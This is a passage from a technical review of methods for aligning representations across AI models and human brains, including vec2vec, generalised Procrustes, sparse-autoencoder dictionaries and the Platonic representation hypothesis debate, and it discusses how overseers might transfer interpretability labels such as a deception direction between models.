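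The method's accuracy varied widely with the texts and models. Jha and colleagues trained it on search questions and Wikipedia text. It still worked well on tweets for most pairings, but on medical records its accuracy for models of different design ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from zero to 72%. Training was also unreliable. Between two unrelated models, only three of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Someone with no paired texts would need another way to tell a good run from a bad one.

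Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with clustering and rotations. The method first sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and measures the similarity between every two cluster centres within the same model. It then looks for the one-to-one matching π between the two sets of centres that maximises

Σ Sᵢⱼ S′π(i)π(j)

where S and S′ hold the similarities in the two models. This is closely related to Gromov-Wasserstein matching. Expanding the squared difference between the two sets of similarities gives two terms that don't depend on π, minus twice this sum, so maximising the sum minimises the squared difference. Matching 20 centres is far easier than matching thousands of texts, and clusters such as sport or medicine should appear in both models even if no text does.

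The matched centres then serve as landmarks. The method describes each text by its similarity to every landmark, which makes the descriptions comparable across the models. Because any single clustering may go wrong, Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and joins the descriptions. Each text in the first model gets a provisional partner, the average of the 50 texts in the second model with the most similar descriptions. Solving the Procrustes problem for these pairs gives a first rotation. The method then rotates the first model's vectors, finds new partners among their nearest neighbours, and fits the rotation again. It repeats this many times, averaging each new matrix with the old one, so the final matrix is only approximately a rotation.

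| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Type of map | Neural networks | Close to a rotation |
| Training texts per model | 1 million | About 26,000 |
| Accuracy over 20 pairings | 82–100% | 96–100% |
| Training time | 1–7 days on a graphics processor | Under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor |

For one pair of models, mini-vec2vec sometimes found a poor solution, with an accuracy of about 90%, until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. Dar tested the method only on the kind of text it was fitted to, so the results don't show whether it would do better than vec2vec on medical records.

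The success of a near-rotation is good evidence that these models share a geometry. Jha and colleagues see their own results as support for a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that well-trained models converge on the same representation. But all five models perform the same task, and each method's two sets of training texts came from one collection, so the sets had the same mixture of topics even though they shared no texts. If one set of representations came from people looking at photographs and the other from a model writing software, their clusters might differ because of the samples, even if the concepts were the same.

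### From one brain to another

Brain data are much scarcer than text. When Jha and colleagues cut one model's training set to 10,000 vectors, vec2vec's accuracy fell to 1%, and 10,000 is also the largest number of images that anyone saw in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the fMRI collection behind many of the decoding studies described earlier. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, nevertheless succeeded with the dataset's eight participants by adapting mini-vec2vec. They fitted everything to images that only one participant had seen, and kept 515 images that everyone had seen for testing. The procedure has five steps:

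1. Train an encoder for each person, which turns about 85,000 voxel values into 128 numbers. Each person saw an image up to three times, and the encoder learns to give those viewings similar vectors and different images different ones. It uses no information about the images' content or about other people's brains.
2. Average each image's vectors over its repeated viewings, then sort each person's vectors into clusters.
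3. For two people, match the cluster centres by their similarities, as in mini-vec2vec.
4. Use the matched centres to find provisional pairs of vectors, solve the Procrustes problem, find new pairs with the resulting rotation, and repeat.
5. Combine the rotations between pairs of people into a single rotation per person, which takes that person's vectors into a common space.

The first step accounts for much of the method's performance. Researchers can test an encoder within one person by using the brain response to one viewing of an image to find the response to another viewing of it among the 515. The correct match ranked 144th on average with the preprocessed voxel data and about fifth with the full encoder.

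The fourth step depends on the clustering's random starting points, some of which lead to poor rotations. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues computed ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people and chose among them by checking for consistency. Rotating from Ana to Ben and then from Ben to Carol should give the same result as rotating from Ana to Carol directly. This check requires no shared images, but it requires at least three systems and can miss errors. If an AI model joined the group and every rotation between the model and a person contained the same mirror image, the reversals would cancel out around each loop and the rotations would still pass the check.

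The fifth step puts all the chosen rotations into one large matrix, with a block for each ordered pair of people. In the ideal case, each block is the product of one person's rotation into the common space and the transpose of another's. The matrix's leading eigenvectors, the directions it stretches most, give an estimate of every person's rotation. Because this uses all the pairs at once, errors in the rotations between individual pairs partly average out.

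To test the result, the researchers mapped one person's vector for an image to another person, then ranked all 515 of the second person's vectors by similarity to the mapped vector. Guessing would put the right image at rank 258 on average.

| Method | Shared images for fitting | Mean rank | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment, reduced voxel data | None | 189.28 | 0.7% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching of the encoders' vectors | None | 80.96 | 46.5% |
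| An image model's features as the common space | None | 5.54 | 48.0% |
| Rotations between two people | None | 2.70 | 78.0% |
| One rotation per person | None | 2.11 | 82% |
| Unregularised linear map | Up to 485 | 3.15 | 77.2% |
| Rotation | Up to 485 | 1.68 | 88.2% |
| Ridge regression | Up to 485 | 1.64 | 88.6% |

Gromov-Wasserstein matching found the right image almost half the time, but its mean rank was poor. It may have found the right arrangement for some pairs of people and a badly wrong one for others. It also used only the 515 test vectors, whereas the rotations used thousands of training images.

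Shared images still help, as the paired rotation shows. But the unpaired rotation beat the paired linear map, which had enough free parameters to fit noise in its few hundred pairs. The paired methods would probably improve with more shared images, so the gap between 1.68 and 2.70 is small partly because the unpaired fit used more images. The 2.11 is also not directly comparable with 1.68, because it combines information from all eight people, while the paired rotation used only two at a time.

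One person's vectors in the common space also predicted another person's voxel responses. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's voxel responses from that person's own vectors, then gave it another person's vectors from the common space. Its predictions correlated with the first person's actual responses at 0.35 on average, about 81% of the correlation it reached with that person's own vectors.

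Marcos-Manchón and colleagues name several limitations. All eight encoders have the same design and training objective, which may have made their outputs more alike. This alone is unlikely to explain how the method identifies individual images, since each encoder was trained separately, but it could make the underlying geometries look more similar than they are. After encoding, the distances between images in one brain correlated at 0.63 with those in another, which is high enough to find images but well below what identical geometries would produce. The data were also unusually good, with many images, repeated viewings and a powerful scanner. The study covers only responses to pictures, and nobody knows whether the method would work for higher-level thought.

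A follow-up study, *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* by Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026), used richer vectors. They divided the cortex into 500 parcels and trained an encoder for each of four people. Each encoder received data from one viewing of an image, with some parcels hidden, and learned to predict its own representation of those parcels during another viewing of the same image. Noise can't be predicted because it differs between viewings, and this pushes the encoder towards information about the image.

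They then aligned the encoders with the procedure of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, but with a separate rotation for each of 66 parcels in visual areas. Among 1,000 images, the right one had a mean rank of 7.45 and came first 59% of the time. With all 500 parcels, the mean rank was 17.45. After alignment, a decoder trained on one person could reconstruct what another had seen, without retraining. Its CLIP score was about 85%, compared with 93% for decoders used on the person they were trained on, 52% without alignment, and 50% by chance. Captions transferred less well, keeping about two-thirds of their score on a standard measure of agreement with human descriptions.

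The method removes the need for shared images, which would help researchers combine existing datasets, although Jassim and colleagues have yet to test it on people from different datasets. It doesn't reduce scanning time, because each encoder needed all of a person's sessions. Some of the correspondence also comes from anatomy, because the method matches each parcel with the parcel at the same place in the other brain. A language model has layers but no parcels in matching places, so aligning one with a brain would be closer to the harder problem that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues solved with one rotation for the whole vector. A model and a brain would also differ far more than two people's brains do.

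### When a failure to match is informative

Unlike a Procrustes fit, matching without pairs can fail visibly, and studies of colour show why this is useful.

Kawakita and colleagues asked people online to judge how different the two colours in a pair looked. The study included 93 colours, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few to reconstruct one person's colour space, so the researchers pooled the answers by group. They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and estimated the distances between colours for each group. They then matched the two sets of distances by the Gromov-Wasserstein method, without using the colours' names or identities. They ran the search 200 times and kept the match with the lowest error.

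Over 20 such draws, the method matched an average of 51% of colours with the same colour in the other group, compared with 1.1% by chance. For 94% of colours, the correct match was among its top five candidates. The method could not have done this if perceived colours formed an evenly spaced wheel, because 93 points around a circle have 186 equally good matchings. Human colour space is evidently lopsided enough to rule out most alternative matchings.

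A related study, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), reports that groups with typical vision and groups with colour-blindness did not match, with only seven of 93 colours (7.5%) matched to their counterparts. The study attributes this to subtle differences caused by red-green colour deficiency. When the researchers instead paired the colours by identity, the correlation between the two tables of distances was 0.57, which on its own might lead someone to conclude that the two groups see colours in much the same way.

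An overseer could use the same contrast to check a paired map between people and a model. If matching without pairs recovered the pairs the researchers had assumed, the map would have independent support. If it didn't, the people's and the model's concepts might be structured differently despite a good correlation, and the overseer would have reason to look at which concepts were matched differently.

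However, a failed match can have other causes. The published version of the same study compared people with typical vision to LAB, a standard mathematical model designed to approximate how different two colours look. Only four of the 93 colours matched, fewer than between the two groups of people. A low matching rate therefore doesn't measure how far apart two systems are.

Noise can also look like a real difference. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) show that noisier answers from the younger children could explain the small differences an earlier study found between the colour spaces of children and adults. One safeguard is to split each population in two and check that the halves match each other before comparing across populations. Kawakita and colleagues included such comparisons for both types of colour vision. If each population matches itself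 but not the other, noise is a much less likely explanation.

Kawakita and colleagues treat a successful match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience of red. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to inferring shared experience from a match, and notes that language models can produce colour similarities that match those of typical viewers without necessarily having any experience of colour. This objection matters less for oversight, which depends on what a model represents and how it uses those representations, whether or not the model experiences anything.

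## Common spaces for several AI models

AI models are much easier to align with one another than brains are. Their activations contain no scanner noise that a map could fit by mistake, and researchers can run a million texts through them. Researchers can also change a network's internal states, such as by deleting a direction from its activations to see whether its answers change. And they can compare a trained network with an untrained copy, a control that has no equivalent in people.

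Researchers still have to choose which layer to use. They also have to either average a text's activations over its tokens (words or pieces of words) or pick one token, because each model splits text into tokens differently.

A common space for AI models would let an overseer reuse one model's labels on another. Suppose researchers have found the direction in model A's activations that represents deception. If R₁ rotates A's activations into the common space and R₂ does the same for model B, multiplying the direction by R₁R₂ᵀ gives the matching direction in B. People would then have to do the hard work of labelling only once. Whether the label means the same thing in B depends on what the two models have in common.

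### Hyperalignment applied to networks

In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied the shared response model from fMRI research to 40 image classifiers. Half were small convolutional networks and half were copies of ResNet18, a deeper network. A related conference abstract by Lu, Ramadge and colleagues, *Measuring representational similarity across neural networks*, calls the approach hyperalignment.

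Lu and colleagues first tested the method on a case with a known answer. They multiplied one network's activations by ten random orthogonal matrices to make ten "networks" that differed only by a rotation, and the method recovered their shared geometry. They then fitted the common space to the real networks using some images and tested it on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the common space explained 91% of the variance for one collection of photographs and 89% for another. It explained less in earlier layers and in ResNet18.

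The last hidden layers of these networks match except for a rotation because each network's output layer takes weighted sums of that layer's activations. The output weights can compensate for any rotation, so training doesn't favor one orientation over another. These networks were also an easy case because they had the same design and were trained on the same data.

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, used generalised Procrustes analysis on more varied groups. One group had 21 image classifiers, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and another had 12 language models. After fitting one rotation per model, the researchers took a model's vector for a new stimulus and looked for the nearest vector in another model:

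| Group | Stimuli to choose from | Chance | Right stimulus first (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5,000 | 0.02% | 64–87% |
| Language models | 300 | 0.33% | 55–97% |

Models can get these scores without having the same geometry. The image classifiers' values along a single dimension of the common space correlated at only 0.35 to 0.53 on average, and the language models' at 0.48 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.5, one model's values account for about a quarter of the variance in another's. Retrieval still works because weak agreement adds up over many dimensions, and because most wrong answers are very different from the right one. A label for something distinctive could therefore transfer between models even when a label for a subtle difference would not.

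In a common space, researchers can also measure how well the models match on each stimulus by how tightly their vectors for it cluster. Saha and colleagues found tight clusters for typical, unambiguous pictures and loose ones for cluttered or unusual pictures. Ranking the pictures by tightness gave similar results for large and small models and for different designs, but an unrelated order for untrained networks.

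*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* measured the same kind of spread across four vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. On the pictures with the least spread, vision models aligned up to twice as well with language models that had read the captions. The spread among three of the vision models weakly predicted how far the fourth would deviate from their average (correlations of 0.21 to 0.43). An overseer could use the spread as a warning that labels may be unreliable for a particular input, which a map between just two systems does not provide.

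### Consistency and retrieval

In *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) compared a common space with separate maps between pairs of models. Ten models need 90 separate maps, one for each ordered pair, but only ten maps into a common space. Separate maps can also be inconsistent, so mapping a label from model A to B and then to C may give a different result from mapping it directly from A to C. In a common space built from rotations, both routes give the same result.

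The researchers tested this on transcripts of TED talks in up to ten languages, with a different model for each language. The task was to take a sentence in one language and find its translation in another:

| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 57.1% | 47.1% | 43.0% |
| Common space (generalised Procrustes) | 57.2% | 47.4% | 43.3% |
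| Generalised CCA | 62.8% | 53.1% | 48.7% |
| Common space with correction | 63.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% |

The common space is more consistent than separate rotations but hardly more accurate. Generalised CCA, the version of CCA for more than two systems, does better because it isn't limited to rotations.

The correction in the last row starts from the ordinary common space. For each sentence, it averages the directions of all the models' vectors. A small neural network, shared by all the models, then learns to move each vector towards that average, with a penalty for moving it too far. In a test with pictures and spoken captions, the correction raised the accuracy of matching a speech model to an image model from about 15% to 29%.

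This correction has a drawback for oversight because it makes each model look more like the group, which could hide the fact that one model represents something in an unusual way. A plain rotation preserves that difference, so researchers can measure it. Achara and colleagues also found plain rotations more reliable when the models had too little in common for their average to be a good guide.

Two further experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse labels. First, the researchers kept a common space fixed and fitted a single rotation for a new model. This worked slightly better than fitting separate maps to all the old models, and nearly as well as rebuilding the space. Second, they trained two image classifiers on such different versions of the same pictures that a direct rotation between them worked poorly. Translating through a common space became steadily more accurate as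 the researchers added ordinary models to that space. A brain and a language model would also be a weakly matched pair, but this experiment involved only artificial networks.

### Five language models

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, used a laptop to build a common space for five small language models. Four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B, are transformers, which can directly access any earlier word. The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size.

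The researchers wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, including facts, questions, nonsense, emotional statements and computer code, and later wrote another 200 to check the results. For each model, they averaged the activations over each text's tokens, reduced them to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, and fitted one rotation. They left code and non-English text out of the main tests because in every model the activations for these texts lie far from all the others, which makes any two models look alike. They fitted the maps on 128 of the remaining 160 texts in each set at a time and tested retrieval among the other 32, where chance accuracy is about 3%.

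| Layer | Common space | Separate linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 91–93% | 82–85% |
| A quarter to three quarters of the way through | 26–40% | 56–67% |

At the final layer, the common space beat the linear maps, which had millions of weights to fit from 128 texts. In the middle layers it did much worse. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that rotations work only where the models have already converged. The middle-layer results are probably worse partly because two directions account for at least 98% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers but only 10–20% in Mamba's, and no rotation can remove that difference. A concept direction from a middle layer would therefore be hard to carry over by rotation alone.

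The space also depended on the texts used to fit it, much as brain maps fitted on still pictures failed on a film. In pools of ten texts, where chance is 10%, retrieval accuracy was 90% for commands and lists, which the fitting data did not include, but only 30% for mathematical expressions. When the researchers added code and non-English text to the fitting data, accuracy on new examples of these two kinds of text rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on the other categories fell by two percentage points.

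A further test shows how a direction in the space can be mislabelled. The space separated arithmetic questions from factual ones, and because Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, a question's position also seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. The nearest other question had the same outcome 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83.3% against a chance level of 77.3%, which is not a significant difference with so few questions. Someone who had labelled this direction "the model knows the answer" would have applied the wrong label to the other four models as well, since it meant only "not arithmetic".

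### Shared dictionaries of features

The axes of a rotated common space are arbitrary, but sparse autoencoders give researchers candidate directions to label. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a version with two steps:

z = TopK(W(a − b)), then â = zD

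The first step turns the activation vector a into a code z, which has one entry per feature and usually far more entries than a. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation from D, a dictionary that holds one vector per feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the rebuilt vector â as close as possible to a.

Limiting the number of active features ties the code to particular axes. For example, rotating the code (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.1, 2.1), which has two active features instead of one. People still have to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most.

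Several models can share one code if each has its own dictionary. Suppose two models process a photograph of a dog in snow, and model A has two units while model B has three:

| Feature | Value in the shared code | Vector in A's dictionary | Vector in B's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Snow | 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Teapot | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Multiplying each vector by its value and adding the results gives (3, 2) for A and (4, 3, 3) for B. The code is the common space, so once someone labels the first feature "dog", the label applies to both models.

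Thasarathan and colleagues train such a code by picking one model at random at each step, encoding its activations, and using the code to rebuild every model's activations for the same images. They applied this to the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, three vision models trained in quite different ways. The shared features ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and faces in crowds. Features common to all three models also tended to be more important, and DINOv2 appeared to have some features that the others lacked.

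Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learn one dictionary of features for several sets of activations. Researchers mostly use them to compare a model before and after further training. A standard crosscoder has to explain both models with the same features, which pushes every feature towards being shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that such a crosscoder almost never produces a feature exclusive to one model, even though the purpose of the comparison is to find differences. The paper instead divides the features in advance into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set, and reconstructs each model's activations only from its own features and the shared ones.

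A standard crosscoder favors shared features, which can make a label misleading. If A has a feature for deception and B has only something vaguely similar, the crosscoder may merge the two, and A's label will describe B's feature poorly. Separate feature sets for each model reduce this risk, and an overseer could also use B's set to see what A's labels don't cover.

*SharedSAE* (2026) learned one dictionary for several language models. It mentions convergence between models as a possible explanation for its success, but claims only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models it tested.

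### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that models converge more closely as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. If this is right, labels should become easier to carry over with each generation of models. For their main evidence, they showed pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The two sets of activations were more similar when the language model was more capable.

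Two similarity measures are central to the dispute. Mutual nearest neighbours finds the items closest to each item in each model, usually ten, and gives the average share that appear in both lists. It ignores how far away the neighbours are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the inner products at once:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two models' activations, centred at zero, with one row per stimulus. CKA is 1 when the models have the same geometry apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

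Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the apparent convergence comes from model size. CKA and other measures based on inner products give unrelated activations higher scores when they have more dimensions. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and is about 1% with 1,024 stimuli and ten neighbours. Depth can also raise scores, because studies often report the best score from comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons.

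To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues calibrate the scores. They shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions, repeat the whole analysis many times, and find the threshold t that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. A score s then becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. Some made-up numbers show how this can reverse a trend:

| Pair of models | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
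|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure based on Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on distances, even short ones. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

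If they are right, labels would carry over better through examples than through directions. Researchers could take texts known to be deceptive, find what lies near them in a second model, and label that neighbourhood. But a direction from "honest" to "deceptive" connects two groups that may be far apart, and matching neighbourhoods don't guarantee that this direction has the same relation to everything else in the second model.

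### Objections to the calibrated result

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It computes each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with capability after calibration, but the growth flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, near or far, rather than on how far apart they are.

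In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but did not clearly increase with model size.

Their objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the calibration itself. The threshold for the best score over all layers follows the highest chance score of any pair of layers, and CKA's chance score is highest where activations spread over many dimensions. Those need not be the layers that produced the best real score. A larger model can therefore lose points because of a layer that had nothing to do with its result. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed model size within four families of language models, where 1 means that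 it always rose with size and −1 that it always fell:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the trend after calibration had the same direction as before in all four families. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The researchers conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

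The trends can also reverse when a processing step is omitted. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, leaving out the step that clips extreme activation values changed the trend for CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend for mutual nearest neighbours, the measure that had survived calibration, from 0.84 to −0.92.

For labels, the amount of agreement may matter more than whether it is growing. Shi and colleagues found that a typical vision model and language model shared about 9% of their ten nearest neighbours among 256 pictures, and less than 1% among 16,384. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because in a larger collection the ten nearest neighbours are closer together and harder to tell apart. The lower figure is still about 14 times chance. At this level of agreement, a broad label such as "animal" might carry over, but a fine distinction probably would not. Two language models given the same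 text agree much more. Gabriel and colleagues found that two models had the same nearest neighbour for 32–41% of texts, compared with 0.6% by chance.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the models differ only in their scale of distance. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, a nonlinear change to the scale explained almost none of the remaining mismatch. The models differ in which things are far from which, so no adjustment of the scale will make a direction transfer from one model to another.

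### Untrained models and shared information that goes unused

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Trained models were also less similar when measured by mutual nearest neighbours, at 0.435 compared with 0.592 for untrained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes models less similar.

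Two untrained networks can process the same text in similar ways, and calibrating against shuffled inputs doesn't remove this similarity from the score. Shuffling destroys the pairing between inputs, so the similarity is missing from the baseline and counts as real. Since untrained networks have learned no concepts, a high score between two models is poor evidence that a label will carry over from one to the other. A better test is to check the label on new examples in the second model and compare the result with the result from an untrained copy.

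Usama and Chang also report that similarity is high (0.875) in the layers before a model's activations show whether it will answer correctly, and low (0.274) afterwards. They expect findings about how models read their input to apply to other models, but not findings about late-stage reasoning. This seems to conflict with the five-model study, in which the final layer aligned best, but the methods differ. Gabriel and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text, which preserves its topic, while Usama and Chang used only the last token, where a model prepares its next word. The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.917 that the same paper reports for deep layers.

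Even information that carries over between models may have little effect on their behaviour. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. There it was right 66% of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When they deleted the relevant directions from a model's activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed. The models shared some information about correctness that a linear probe can find, but they hardly used it. Researchers can test any label they carry into a new model the same way, by deleting its direction and seeing whether the behaviour the label is supposed to explain changes.

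## Mapping AI models onto human brains and judgments

Generalised Procrustes analysis only requires that each participant's matrix have one row per stimulus, so researchers can treat an AI model as one more participant. They would do best to build the common space from the people alone, because including the model in the average would pull the space towards the model. They could then map one of the model's layers into the space and compare how close its vectors are to the human ones with how close another person's are.

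Few studies have done exactly this. Most compare a model with one person and one region of the brain at a time.

### Linear prediction and distance matrices

Researchers usually map a model onto a brain by linear prediction. They show a person and the model the same stimuli and fit a map, generally by ridge regression, that predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the model's activations. They then score the predictions on new stimuli. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 used this method.

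The main alternative to fitting a map is to correlate distance matrices. For each system, researchers calculate the distance between the pattern vectors for each pair of stimuli, which gives 4,950 distances for 100 stimuli. They then correlate the two systems' lists of distances. This avoids the risk that a fitted map will pick up noise or reshape the model's geometry.

The two methods can give different results on the same data. Suppose a person sees four pictures: a dog and a van, each once in bright light and once in the dark. An early visual area responds with 1 to the bright pictures and 0 to the dark ones. A layer of an AI model has two units, one responding with 1 to bright pictures and the other with 1 to animals. Linear prediction gives a perfect score, because a weight of 1 on the first unit and 0 on the second reproduces the area's response. But the distances between pictures in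 the model and in the brain area correlate at only 0.5, because the model also separates dogs from vans and the area doesn't.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Researchers often use a noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the recordings, which they can estimate by recording one person repeatedly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that researchers should also report how well one brain matches another. Turing's original test was whether a machine's behaviour could pass for a person's. The new test also requires the machine's internal representations to differ from a brain's by no more than two brains differ from each other.

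Researchers calculate the distance between each pair of people's recordings and between the model and each person, then compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test shows no difference between the sets and the model is not systematically further from people than they are from one another.

Because people differ, this standard is usually lower than the noise ceiling, and models come closer to it than the usual reports suggest. Feather and colleagues cite studies of the visual cortex in macaques and mice in which linear prediction from a model scored about 90% as high as prediction from one animal to another. However, the best models fell far short of the standard in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, and a study of human hearing found a clear gap when comparing distance matrices.

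Passing depends on the measure used. Feather and colleagues treat each measure as its own test and recommend the strictest one that suits the scientific question. With little data, it is also easy to find no difference even when one exists. Ten people make only 45 pairs, and pairs that share a person are not independent.

Noise can favour the model too, because comparing two brains involves two noisy recordings, while comparing a model with a brain involves only one. Feather and colleagues therefore divide each score by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. The first is how well repeated recordings agree, and the second is how well predictions agree when the map is fitted to separate repeats. If a model's predictions correlate with a voxel at 0.30, and the reliabilities are 0.72 and 0.50, the corrected score is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. A study that skips this step, or estimates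 the reliabilities badly, can pass a model only because the brain recordings were noisy.

### A model and a person in the same space

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, whose method aligned eight people's brains without shared images, also tested how well AI models fit each person's space. They fitted two kinds of map from the final layer of each of four models to the person's 128-number brain vectors. One was as close to a rotation as the vectors' different dimensions allow, and the other was ridge regression. They then ran the same retrieval test they had used between people, with 515 images, where guessing would give a mean rank of 258.

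| Mapped onto a person's brain vectors | Near-rotation: mean rank | Right image first | Ridge regression: mean rank | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (language model, given captions) | 35.62 | 8% | 27.05 | 11% |
| CLIP (images and text) | 21.65 | 23% | 7.86 | 44% |
| ViT (images) | 13.33 | 29% | 8.85 | 41% |
| DINOv2 (images) | 22.71 | 24% | 5.86 | 51% |
| Another person | 2.11 | 82% | 1.64 | 89% |

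Every model did far better than chance, so an AI model can be mapped into the space, but it is a poor substitute for another person. The rotation columns probably understate the difference, because the models' maps used thousands of images paired with the person's responses, whereas the rotations between people used no pairs. On the other hand, all the people's vectors came from encoders of the same design, and another layer of a model might have matched better than the final one.

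Ridge regression brought the models closer to the brain data by changing the models' geometry. DINOv2's distances correlated with the brain's at 0.24 after the near-rotation and at 0.57 after ridge regression, compared with 0.63 between people. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues conclude that the models contain information relevant to brain responses but need a flexible map to align it with those responses, so the match in distances after ridge regression is weak evidence that the models resemble the brain.

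High agreement on distances also doesn't guarantee that the space keeps fine detail. In another test, the researchers used a language model's features as the common space and predicted positions in it from each person's brain activity. Distances then correlated at 0.76 between people, higher than with their own brain vectors, but the right image ranked first only 35% of the time. Perhaps the language model's space keeps the broad differences between scenes but loses the details that distinguish one beach from another.

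How well a model fits also depends on the brain region. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compared distance matrices from 37 models with those from 360 cortical regions in the same eight people. Vision models matched best in the regions where people's matrices were most alike. The vision models' early layers matched early visual cortex, and their deepest layers matched a region towards the side and back of the brain that responds to animals, people and social scenes.

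The language models had learned to predict the next word and received only captions of the pictures. They mainly matched that same lateral region, where they did better than the vision models. In early visual cortex, their correlations were near zero or negative, meaning they tended to group pictures that this part of the brain separates.

Even in the lateral region, the match may depend more on which things a caption mentions than on how the sentence combines them. How well a language model's first layer matched the region almost entirely predicted how well its later layers did (a correlation of 0.97), even though the later layers compute how the words relate. An overseer needs to distinguish "the guard deceived the thief" from "the thief deceived the guard", and a match based mostly on which things are mentioned might not be enough for that.

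### Why a good predictor can have the wrong organisation

*Only Brains Align with Brains* tested 47 vision models with the NeuroAI Turing Test, using brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. The researchers fitted linear maps from the models to 19 visual regions using 1,000 of the videos, then scored the maps on 102 others. They also compared distance matrices.

The best models matched or beat the scores between people in almost every region on linear prediction, but not on distance matrices. The largest version of V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from videos by predicting their hidden parts, was among the best overall. On distance matrices, it reached 86% of the score between people in one region, 57% in the primary visual cortex and 30% in a region that responds to faces.

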